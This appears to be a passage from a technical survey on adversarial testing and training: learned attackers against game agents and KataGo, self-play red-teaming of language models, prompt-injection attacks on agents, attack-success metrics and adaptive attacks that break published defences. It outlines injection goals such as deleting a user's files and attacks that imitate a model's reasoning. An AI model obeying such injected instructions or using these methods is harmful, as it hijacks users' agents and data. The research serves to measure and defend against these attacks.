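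The researchers tested real cars among virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method can reduce the miles required by 99.99%, for example from 100 million to 10,000. The article's headline gives a smaller factor of one thousand for time and cost. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* explains that the work mainly covered moving objects and the shape of the road, and that the researchers had yet to add conditions such as weather. The estimated crash rate therefore leaves out crashes caused by fog or ice. Scarce rewards remain an obstacle in this field. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes a different remedy, a continuous measure of danger that guides the learner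 throughout a drive.

### Opponents trained against a fixed player

In a two-player game, the attacker can be the opponent, which acts on every turn but can make only legal moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used contests between simulated robots. The target's weights stayed fixed, so the attacker faced an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a reward only at the end of each episode.

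In one game that Gleave and colleagues studied, the target is a runner that has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker beat the runner in 47% of episodes, while the trained attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attacker had been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Training the attacker took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million or more used to train the targets.

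The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses immediately. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the attacker. Against two other targets, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did.

These targets were far from expert, so it was unclear whether stronger players would have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They then blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained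 another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

The second attacker won all 1,048 test games against the protected KataGo without lookahead. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unprotected KataGo examining 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. But it lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo and had not become good at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the attacker's game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

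Training this attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Games late in training took a lot of computing power because KataGo examined so many positions. The attacker also queried KataGo's network while planning its own moves, so it made more queries than the number of games suggests.

The attacker started with random weights, partly because Wang and colleagues wanted it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger ordinary player. A random player loses almost every game to KataGo, so they used a curriculum of 28 stages, similar to those that later worked against language models. The attacker played 11 saved versions from KataGo's training history, then the latest version with increasing lookahead. It moved on after winning more than half of its games, or three quarters in the later stages. It could also learn a little from lost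 games, because KataGo's training method includes side tasks such as predicting who will own each point on the board.

Later work has found similar weaknesses elsewhere. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained attackers beat newer versions of KataGo that had practiced against the ring attack. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it is hard to train players for the fighting game Street Fighter with existing methods so that a dedicated opponent cannot exploit them. Some developers now routinely train such opponents to measure how exploitable a program is. For example, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains one against a frozen Liar's Poker program. This gives only a lower limit on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

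### Do weaker versions fail in the same way?

The Go experiments also test the assumption behind the failure predictor. An attack that worked on a very early version of KataGo transferred poorly to a much stronger intermediate version and to the latest one. An attack on the latest version worked on the intermediate version but not on the early one. Wang and colleagues suggest that different versions have their own vulnerabilities. The comparison is indirect because the experiments tested ways of playing instead of starting situations, and the early version was also a much smaller network.

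A curriculum can handle such differences because the attacker keeps learning at every stage. But a predictor trained on old failures and then left unchanged will rate situations as safe even when they trigger a weakness found only in the final agent. The tester then rarely picks those situations and misses the fault, as in the driving example.

Before relying on a predictor, a team can check for this by training it only on early versions of the agent and testing how well it predicts the failures of a later version that still fails often enough to measure. Poor predictions would be a clear warning, but good ones would not guarantee that the predictor works on the final agent. The team can also use a search method that does not depend on older versions. MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for a varied set of game situations that a finished agent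 handles badly, without training an attacker.

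## Training a defender against a learned attacker

Developers look for failures mainly to remove them. Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. If the attacks come from a fixed collection, the model may learn to recognize only those. Self-play trains the attacker and defender at the same time, so once the defender learns to resist an attack, the attacker is no longer rewarded for it and has to find another.

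### What an equilibrium guarantees

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat this as a game between two players. The attacker writes a prompt x, the defender writes a reply y, and a reward model gives the exchange a score r between −1 and 1. A harmful reply scores below zero, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but useless. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it:

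$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing its policy while the other's stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that at this equilibrium the defender's replies score at least zero on every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never writes.

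Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt drew replies with an average score below zero. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium policy must already push the average score at least that low. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores zero, so this was not an equilibrium.

In the theorem, a reply counts as safe if the reward model scores it as safe, so the defender may still give harmful replies that the reward model fails to detect. A defender that refuses every request also satisfies the theorem, so it doesn't guarantee that the defender is useful.

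A small query budget causes a bigger problem. The proof assumes that the attacker is a best response, meaning that no other attacker would do better against this defender. If neither player could gain more than ε by switching, the same reasoning still shows that every prompt scores at least −2ε. But ε depends on the best attack that exists, and an attacker trained with few queries may fall far short of it. Suppose the defender scores zero or better on everything the attacker tries, while one untried prompt would score −1. The attacker could then gain at least 1 by switching to that prompt, so ε is at least 1. The proof then guarantees at best that no prompt scores below −2, which is useless because scores never go below −1.

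Training curves look the same whether training has reached a true equilibrium with a safe defender or the attacker is too weak to find the remaining failures. In both cases, the attacker keeps failing and neither model improves. Resisting a weak attacker shows only that the defender resists the kinds of attack that attacker writes.

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites simple requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, into deceptive ones, and the defender answers the rewritten requests. The rewards used in training differ from those in the theorem. The defender earns points for refusing harmful requests and loses points for refusing harmless ones, which discourages it from refusing everything. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters.

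| Training | Disguised harmful requests that worked | Disguised harmless requests answered | Win rate in general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, on fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model much harder to break than training on fixed attacks did. It also made the model much worse at general chat, judged against GPT-4o's answers. Mixing in ordinary question-and-answer examples restored its chat performance but reduced the safety gain by ten points. The side effects also varied between models. With the ordinary examples included, Llama-3.1-8B still lost about three points in general chat and answered 93.6% of the disguised harmless requests, down from 98.4%.

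The self-play attacker also varied its tactics more. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic made up no more than 30% of its attacks.

The trained defenders were still far from the outcome the theorem describes. X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation over several turns, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 76% of the time before self-play and 66% afterwards. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' training game writes only one message, so even a perfect equilibrium would not guarantee safety in longer conversations.

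### The defender also runs out of signal

A defender trained with GRPO learns from groups too, each made up of K runs on the same attack. If the attack hijacks the defender with probability s, the defender resists with probability 1 − s. Putting 1 − s in place of s in the formula for informative groups gives

$$1-\big(1-(1-s)\big)^K-(1-s)^K \;=\; 1-s^K-(1-s)^K$$

which is the formula from before. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore gives the defender an informative group of eight only 7.7% of the time. A defender that always resists learns nothing more from a reward for resisting. An attack that always works is just as uninformative, because the defender never produces a good response that training could reinforce.

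The two players can still differ in how much they learn from the same attacks. Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks for one scenario, one of which always works while the others never do. These attacks form an informative group for the attacker, which learns a great deal from the one success. The defender then runs eight times on each attack, which gives it eight groups. It is hijacked in all eight runs on the attack that works and in none of the others. Because the outcome is the same for every run within a group, the defender learns nothing from any of them.

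Rewarding the defender for finishing the user's task restores some training signal. A common reward is 1 if the agent finishes the task without carrying out the injected instruction, and 0 otherwise. If the agent always resists but finishes the task only 70% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight are informative. An agent rewarded only for resisting could protect itself from every injection by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious, and this reward removes that incentive.

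The defender mostly learns from those groups how to finish tasks while an injection is present. This is useful, but it doesn't make the defender more resistant to attacks it hasn't seen. The reward also treats being hijacked and stopping early as equally bad. If six of eight runs succeed, one is hijacked and one stops early, both failures have an advantage of −1.73.

Zhang and colleagues reward these outcomes differently in CoER. Their defender earns 1 if it finishes safely, −0.2 if it is not hijacked but fails to finish, and −1 if it is hijacked, whether or not it finishes. They train with proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO, but if these rewards were normalized within the same group, the successes would have an advantage of +0.55, the unfinished run −1.11 and the hijacked run −2.22.

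### How GPT-Red trains against many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red learned by self-play against a group of defenders. Both sides start as strong reasoning models. Wallace and colleagues then repeat seven steps:

1. They draw a training environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. They choose a place for the attack, usually a tool's response, and a goal such as deleting the user's files. They also give the attacker whatever information it needs, such as the user's latest message.
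3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Programs and language model judges check that the attack follows the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Software inserts the submitted attack and resumes the defender's run from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
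7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Before training at full scale, Wallace and colleagues studied this loop with a smaller GPT-5-series defender, on tasks where a user message tries to override a higher-ranking instruction. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker made simple attempts to override the instructions early on and produced more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, only later.

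They then trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. One was a frozen model that only wrote attacks, another was a frozen model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and the third kept learning through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks held out from training. We would expect this from the scarcity argument, because an improving defender learns less and less from a frozen attacker.

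Self-play also produced better attackers. Later attackers beat nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier attackers did, so the attacker was not just replacing old skills with new ones. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender it had practiced on but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on one style of attack.

In preliminary experiments, for which Wallace and colleagues give no figures, training against a single defender often caused mode collapse, even in self-play. Using several defenders, each robust to different attacks, gave the attacker a reason to probe each one for its weaknesses. To test whether it did, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

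A varied group of defenders probably also gives the attacker more signal, though Wallace and colleagues do not make this argument. If one defender resists every attack, the attacker can still learn from the others, much as it would from the easier targets in a curriculum.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI trained GPT-Red on models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2, so the gains from one GPT-5 model to the next are partly due to the same approach.

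Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of attack that they had kept out of its training:

- They sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each worked against a defender model. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- They held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.
- They had GPT-Red attack each model in their replica of a public red-teaming contest, with permission to test and revise its attacks.
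- They replayed attacks that people had written for the original contest.

On the held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the category. In the contest replica, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. It also resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which was not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker.

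These are large improvements, but the results vary widely with the attacks used. In the weakest category, nearly half of the held-out attacks still worked, although grading errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures. The figure below 4% comes from GPT-Red, which had not been trained against GPT-5.6. The defender was therefore the last to be trained, and the attacker was not a best response to it. A later attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Terra itself broke it in 45% of AgentDyn scenarios, which shows this gap in the equilibrium argument in practice.

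### Restarting a stalled game

Self-play stalls if one player gets too far ahead. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because resisting a weak attack is easier than discovering a strong one. Both models then have almost no successful attacks to learn from.

Their remedy is to train the attacker first, against a frozen model, and then train the attacker and defender in alternating turns of ten steps. They trained attackers to draw harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B and compared defenders trained with and without the first stage, using three training runs of each. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 21.8% with the first stage and 32.1% without it. The runs without it had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to measure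 the benefit precisely. The average was also lower with the first stage on the other three benchmarks.

Training against a stronger attacker made the defender safer, but the defender also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the main experiment, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. The share of these harmless requests that the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%, compared with 99.2% before training. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

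Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders refuse less than Self-RedTeam's. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they give compliance rates of 93.6% to 95.6% for their defenders and 82.8% for Self-RedTeam's. But they took the Self-RedTeam figure from a third paper, and Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for the same base model. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that one method causes more refusals than the other.

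The two players can also cycle through the same strategies. The defender learns to resist attack A, the attacker switches to B, and the defender forgets how to resist A while learning to resist B. In CoER, Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training each player partly against saved earlier versions of its opponent. Earlier attackers expose the defender to old attacks again, and earlier defenders give the attacker a wider range of behavior to train against.

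This helped only a little. On 1,187 cases where the attacker could adapt its injections during the task, the untrained agent was hijacked 41.3% of the time. Training the defender alone on fixed templates lowered the rate to 31.0%. Training the attacker and defender against each other's latest versions instead lowered it to 28.1%, and adding past opponents lowered it to 25.8%.

The largest improvement came after self-play had ended. Zhang and colleagues used attackers saved during self-play to attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept the runs in which the stronger model finished its task safely, added some successful runs without an attack, and trained the defender to imitate these 5,760 demonstrations. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%. Demonstrations can help where rewards cannot because they show the defender what to do even if it never succeeds on its own.

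| Remedy | ASR without it | ASR with it | Usefulness without it | Usefulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the attacker first (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 32.1% | 21.8% | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Adding past opponents (Zhang and colleagues) | 28.1% | 25.8% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Adding demonstrations (Zhang and colleagues) | 25.8% | 0.2% | 79.2% | 80.5% |

Usefulness in the top row is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered. In the other rows it is the share of tasks that the agent finished when nobody attacked it. None of the remedies reduced usefulness much, and the differences are small enough to be noise.

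The demonstrations alone might have been enough to train the defender, without self-play. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained four defenders on the same number of demonstrations from the same stronger models.

| Starting defender | Attacks faced by the stronger models | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed templates | 15.0% |
| Untrained | Saved attackers | 6.0% |
| From self-play | Fixed templates | 9.0% |
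| From self-play | Saved attackers | 0.25% |

Self-play therefore improved both the starting defender and the attacks for the demonstrations. But imitation alone, with fixed templates and no self-play, also beat self-play without demonstrations. A team with access to a more robust model might get much of the benefit by imitating it, though this isn't an option for a developer whose own model is already the most robust available.

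Zhang and colleagues also froze the final defender and kept training an attacker against it to look for a better response. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is encouraging, but a cold start could produce the same result as a robust defender. Giving four saved attackers two attempts each raised the share of cases broken from 0.25% to about 5%. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, adaptive attacks written by GPT-5.4 still hijacked the final defender in 14.1% of cases. The rate was 15.8% for the defender trained with self-play alone, so the demonstrations added little protection against this different attacker.

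### When more attacks make a weaker defender

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker with more successes provides better training data for a defender. The researchers used two methods from earlier sections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to train one attacker each on 560 cases from AgentDyn, and saved every attack that worked. They then trained defenders on the saved attacks and tested the defenders on 40 cases from AgentDojo. The tests used three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training: one set of fixed injections and two search methods that could make about 250 attempts per case. The main measure is the success rate of whichever of the three did best.

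PISmith found 7,132 working attacks against Qwen3-4B and succeeded at least once in 69% of the training cases, compared with 4,282 attacks and 33% for RL-Hammer. But after reinforcement learning, the defender trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 19 of the 40 test cases, compared with 11 for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

The sample is small enough that two equally robust defenders, each facing 40 independent cases, would still differ by at least eight cases about 8% of the time. Results from the other three setups are much closer. SFT in the table means supervised fine-tuning, which trains the defender to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection.

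| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in three of the four setups, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two cases. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more successful attacks always produce a better defender, but only weak evidence that PISmith's data is worse than RL-Hammer's.

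He and colleagues think that both attackers repeated a few strategies across many cases. PIPETTE therefore pays its attacker for new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers, and an embedding model encodes each description. The method then builds a "dictionary" of basic strategies by solving

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

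The columns of X are the descriptions, the columns of D are the basic strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term penalizes a poor fit, and the second keeps most entries of Γ at zero, so that each attack is represented by only a few strategies.

When a new attack succeeds, the method finds the dictionary entries that best match it, and a language model scores how fully they explain the attack, from 0 to 1. The attacker receives an extra reward of 1 − E, where E is this score. Failed attacks receive no extra reward, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange text that does not work. The method rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals but keeps the old strategies, so an attacker that returns to one of them receives little extra reward.

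PIPETTE's attacker found 8,299 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other attackers did, and its data produced the most robust defender in all four setups. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. The collections differ in size and in how the researchers sampled them, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. *Active Attacks* found a similar benefit from varied attacks when training chatbots to refuse.

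Robustness alone can be a misleading goal, because training against attacks can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. After SFT on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B had one of the lower hijacking rates in the table, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. With PIPETTE's attacks, that share fell to 29.9% after SFT and 35.1% after reinforcement learning.

PIPETTE reduces this cost with a reward for individual tokens. During training, the developer knows which text is the injection. The defender first acts without any help. The method then calculates how likely each token it wrote would have been under two different hints:

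$$r_j=\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid \text{context, told to ignore the injection})}{\pi(y_j\mid \text{context, told to obey the injection})}$$

A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first hint and 0.2 under the second has a score of log 3, or about 1.1, so training makes it more likely. The method subtracts the average from these scores and limits extreme values, then adds them to the usual advantage. The defender can therefore still get a training signal when every run in a group has the same outcome. But the method can only teach the defender to act as it would if someone pointed out the injection, so it depends on the model already behaving well with that hint.

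With this reward and some training in checking whether each action serves the user's request, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, both slightly above their starting levels. In tests of the full method on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger of the two search attacks succeeded in two of 40 cases (5%), compared with 70% before training. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, and a model with just 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks. The larger model also finished fewer of its tasks under attack, 90% compared with 97.5%.

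A few months earlier, the same researchers had reported a related problem in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They added RL-Hammer's attacks to a training set of fixed attacks, but the added attacks clustered around two templates. Training gave no protection against one unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7% (from 108 to 129 of 420 cases), though an increase of that size could be chance. The training did help overall, as the average success rate over all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

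ReTA, the defence proposed in that paper, has the agent reason about whether each planned action follows from the user's request. Adding this reasoning to the supervised training lowered the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks to 4.2%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 27.5% of cases, down from 40% without the reasoning.

Training a defender on attacks that miss some cases can create a new weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case Anthropic documented, in which early versions of a model trained to recognize injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted.

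### Defended Go programs

A robust defender should be easier to build in Go, where the rules are fixed and the winner is always clear. After the ring attack was discovered, KataGo's developers added positions from this kind of attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it, and the other replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer.

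Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the ring attack. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples they had practiced on without learning a general way to evaluate rings.

As with GPT-5.6, the order of training matters, because a defender that looks robust against earlier attackers may fail against one trained after it. Alternating between training the attacker and the defender for several rounds did not solve the problem, even though each round gave the defender new failures to learn from.

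### How many queries a robust learner needs

Learning theory can show which kinds of feedback make robustness possible. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that must classify strings of bits correctly even after an adversary changes up to ρ bits in each string. It compares two kinds of query about the region around a training example.

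With a membership query, the learner picks one nearby string and asks for its correct label, which can be nearly useless. Suppose the correct label is "yes" only when 40 particular bits are all 1, and the adversary may change 20 bits. About half of all random strings have 0s in at most 20 of those positions, so an adversary that knows the rule can change them into strings whose correct label is "yes". A learner that doesn't know which bits matter will almost always get the answer "no", whichever nearby string it picks. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for rules of this kind, the number of examples and queries needed can grow exponentially with ρ.

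An equivalence query is much more powerful. The learner presents its current rule and asks whether it makes any mistake in the region around an example. If it does, the reply includes one such mistake. Suppose the learner uses a method that makes at most M mistakes before it has the right rule, whatever order the examples come in. It checks each of its m examples, corrects its rule whenever a query returns a mistake, and starts checking again. It can make at most M corrections, so it needs at most

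$$m(M+1)$$

queries. For rules that require certain bits out of 100 to have particular values, a standard method makes at most 101 mistakes. With 1,000 examples, the learner would need at most 102,000 queries.

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if the learner's queries cover a smaller region than the adversary can reach, robust learning is impossible for many kinds of rule unless the learner can assume something about how the examples are distributed. Testing a defender on a narrower range of attacks than real adversaries can use has the same weakness.

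In adversarial training, the learned attacker takes the place of the equivalence query, since it looks for a mistake near each scenario and returns one if it can. An equivalence query always finds a mistake if one exists, and the bound on the number of queries depends on this. But a learned attacker with a small budget often misses mistakes, and each miss gives the defender the same feedback as a correct answer.

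## Judging what a search has shown

When an attacker fails, either the target is robust or the search was poor, and the success rate alone cannot show which. A high success rate also depends on the number of attempts and the choice of scenarios. For example, Yin and colleagues' curriculum-trained attacker had an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra.

These two rates matter for different threats. ASR@1 applies when an attacker sends one poisoned email to each of a thousand people. About 183 of the emails would work if the recipients' agents were like those in the test. ASR@k is a better measure of the threat from an attacker who wants one particular company's files and can keep trying, where k is the number of tries they can make before anyone notices.

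### From one attempt to many

If each independent attempt at scenario z succeeds with probability s, then

$$\text{ASR@}k=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\,1-(1-s_z)^k\,\big]$$

ASR@1 is the average of s across scenarios, while ASR@10 also depends on how s varies between them. The Terra results don't fit the same s in every scenario, but they could come from either of two very different patterns.

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario breaks 18.3% of the time | 45% of scenarios break 40% of the time, the rest never | Success rates taper gradually towards zero |
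|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 87% | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | 100% | 45% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 45% | 79% |

The last column uses a beta distribution, a standard curve for describing how probabilities vary, with parameters 0.207 and 0.923. If the middle pattern is right, 55% of the scenarios are safe from this attacker however often it tries, but if the last pattern is right, the attacker will eventually succeed in most of that 55%.

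The number of successes in each scenario would help to tell the patterns apart. Only about 4% of the broken scenarios would have exactly one success in ten attempts in the middle pattern, compared with about a quarter in the last. Readers can therefore extrapolate much more reliably if a tester publishes these counts and not just the two averages.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the tapering pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Averaged over a collection of problems, it often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems have extremely low success rates. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to s^(a−1), the share of scenarios still unbroken after many attempts is proportional to

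$$\int_0^\infty s^{a-1}e^{-ks}\,ds=\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a}$$

In the table's last column, a is 0.207, so making ten times as many attempts leaves about 62% of the unbroken scenarios still unbroken.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) has data for trying this. Its adaptive attacker placed injections in web pages read by an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while a detector screened each page. The attacker broke 60.4% of 1,024 tasks within 8 attempts and 69.6% within 16, so doubling the attempts multiplied the unbroken share by 0.77, from 39.7% to 30.4%. The measured ASR at 64 attempts was 84.2%. Assuming the next two doublings had the same effect gives an estimate of 82%, while assuming each further attempt had the same chance of breaking a remaining task as those between 8 and 16 gives 94%.

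The power law did well there, but it can fail when the attacker learns during the attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 language model agents attack each scenario together. The agents shared notes, could see one another's best attempts, and tested up to 320 injections per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, they broke 13% of 100 scenarios within the first 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

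Independent attempts with fixed success rates would not be expected to produce that curve. If 13% of scenarios break within 150 such attempts, the formula predicts that at most 26% will break within 320, and fewer if some scenarios are harder than others. With only 100 scenarios, luck could explain the difference, but later attempts may also have been better because the agents could build on earlier findings. A team that stopped at 150 attempts and assumed the curve would flatten would have been too optimistic.

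### The mix of scenarios

An average also depends on a benchmark's mix of scenarios. When Yin and colleagues ran the Terra attacker on AgentDojo, ten attempts broke 17.7% of the office scenarios, 26.4% of the banking ones, 36.4% of the travel ones and 91.4% of the simulated Slack ones. The overall figure was 29.9%, but it would be 43% if the four groups had equal weight. For a company whose agent reads Slack messages, the 91.4% is more relevant than either average.

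A large number of cases can also make a result look more precise than it is. AgentDyn has 560 cases, which would give the 45.0% figure a standard error of about 2 points if they were independent. But the cases reuse 60 user tasks, and if cases that share a task always had the same outcome, the standard error would be about 6 points. The true standard error is probably somewhere in between.

### Forecasting rare failures

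A developer may be able to test a thousand inputs before release, while users will send many millions. A failure that never occurred in testing could then occur every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from small tests by measuring how close each input comes to causing a failure.

They estimate the probability p that the model misbehaves on each test input, even if it behaves well when actually run. For a specific harmful output, token probabilities can reveal values of p far too small to detect by repeated sampling. The method then looks only at the inputs with the highest probabilities and converts each to a score:

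$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

For these top inputs, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line and extends it to scores that only about one input in a million would reach. In effect, it assumes that −ln p for the worst input shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has a p of 0.0006%, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.034%. The values of −ln p are about 12 and 8, so testing ten times as many inputs multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 inputs should then have a −ln p of about 5.3, or a p of about 0.5%, and the worst of 100,000 should have a p of about 3%. Testers could thus predict an input that causes misbehavior about once in 35 tries, even if the model never misbehaved in their test.

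Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted several kinds of misbehavior, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. The method works only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use and the line stays straight beyond the data. If a new kind of input triggers a weakness that no test input came close to triggering, the forecast will miss it.

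An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks the first condition by looking for inputs unlike the ordinary ones. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting what ordinary users will run into, or what a fixed attacker would find with more samples, than what a newly trained attacker could do. It is also harder to apply to agents when code returns only success or failure, because that result doesn't show how close an input came to succeeding.

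### When a stronger attacker arrives

The best-known warning about low attack success rates is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. As the title suggests, real attackers have the advantage of being able to study a defence before choosing an attack. The researchers tuned and scaled up gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human red-teaming for each defence, and broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

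Damianakis and Psounis report attack success rates of 95% or more against defences including Meta-SecAlign and three that need no retraining. Of these three, spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and MELON reruns the agent without the request to see whether it takes the same actions. The defences' original tests may have been accurate for the attacks they used, but they were a misleading guide to what someone trying to beat the defence could achieve.

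The detector in *BrowseSafe++* shows the same gap on a smaller scale. It blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original injections, but when the attacker had 64 attempts to adapt, the detector lowered the ASR only from 93.6% to 84.2%. It helped more against an attacker with eight attempts, lowering the ASR from 78.9% to 60.4%.

The retests do not show that every defence will fail. Damianakis and Psounis note that some systems, such as CaMeL, restrict what untrusted text can influence, whatever that text says. Rewording an injection is not a useful test of such a system, so a tester would have to look for design mistakes or for harmful actions that the system still permits.

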